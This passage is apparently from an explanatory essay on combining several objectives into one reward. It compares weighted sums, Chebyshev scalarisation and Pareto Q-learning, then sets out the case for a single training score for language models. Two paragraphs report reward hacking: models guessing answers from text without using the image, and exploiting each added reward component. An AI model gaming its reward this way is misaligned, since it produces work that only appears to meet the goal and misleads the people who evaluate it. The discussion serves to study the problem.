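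In the first world, a submarine looks for treasure, and the more valuable treasures are farther away. Ten plans are best trade-offs, meaning that no other plan gets more treasure in less time. The researchers tried 11 sets of weights in each of ten trials. The weighted sum found only the two extremes, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. A Chebyshev rule, which tries to minimize the largest weighted shortfall, found three. Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the objectives separate and stores many plans, found nine.

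One of the plans that the weighted sum missed collects 6.78 of treasure in 7.46 units of time. The weight on treasure must be above 0.53 for this plan to score higher than going to the nearest treasure (1 in 1 unit of time), and below 0.09 for it to score higher than going to the most valuable one (18.61 in 8.64 units). No weight meets both conditions, though someone with at most 8 units of time to spare might well want this plan.

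The second world had three objectives and many more situations. The weighted sum found 12 trade-offs and the Chebyshev rule found 9, and the weighted sum's were better overall. Pareto Q-learning could not run because it had too much to store. Weighted sums can therefore miss most of the good trade-offs, but the alternatives are not always better. Methods that keep a table of plans would not work for a language model.

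### The case for one score

The best argument for a single score is that training needs one. Each update has to move every one of a language model's many adjustable values up or down. Suppose the reward for helpfulness would raise a value by 2, and the reward for safety would lower it by 1. With equal weights, the update raises the value by 1. If safety counts three times as much, the update lowers it by 1. The update can't be calculated without some rule for settling such conflicts. All the methods used here to train language models, including GDPO, compute one number for each answer before they change the model.

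The step at which several scores are combined into one matters, because later steps can't recover the information that is lost. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of models that handle both images and text. When a single reward covers both reasoning and use of the image, a model can exploit the gaps this leaves, for example by guessing the answer from the text without using the image.

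According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. OpenAI's thumbs signal seems to have been such a component. A developer with one well-tested score has fewer ways to go wrong, if the score covers what matters.

Another argument is that people can inspect explicit weights and debate them. If a company counts safety twice as much as brevity, it can publish that figure and defend it. This is an advantage over a reward model whose trade-offs nobody chose, like the one that scored answers about the Pell Grant. But people can't tell from the weights alone how the trained model will behave. Halving the weight on brevity hardly changed the length of answers, and adding up medical criteria with visible weights produced worse advice than using a judge's overall score, whose weights nobody can see. A developer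 who wants explicit weights therefore also has to test the trained model on criteria that were not part of its reward.
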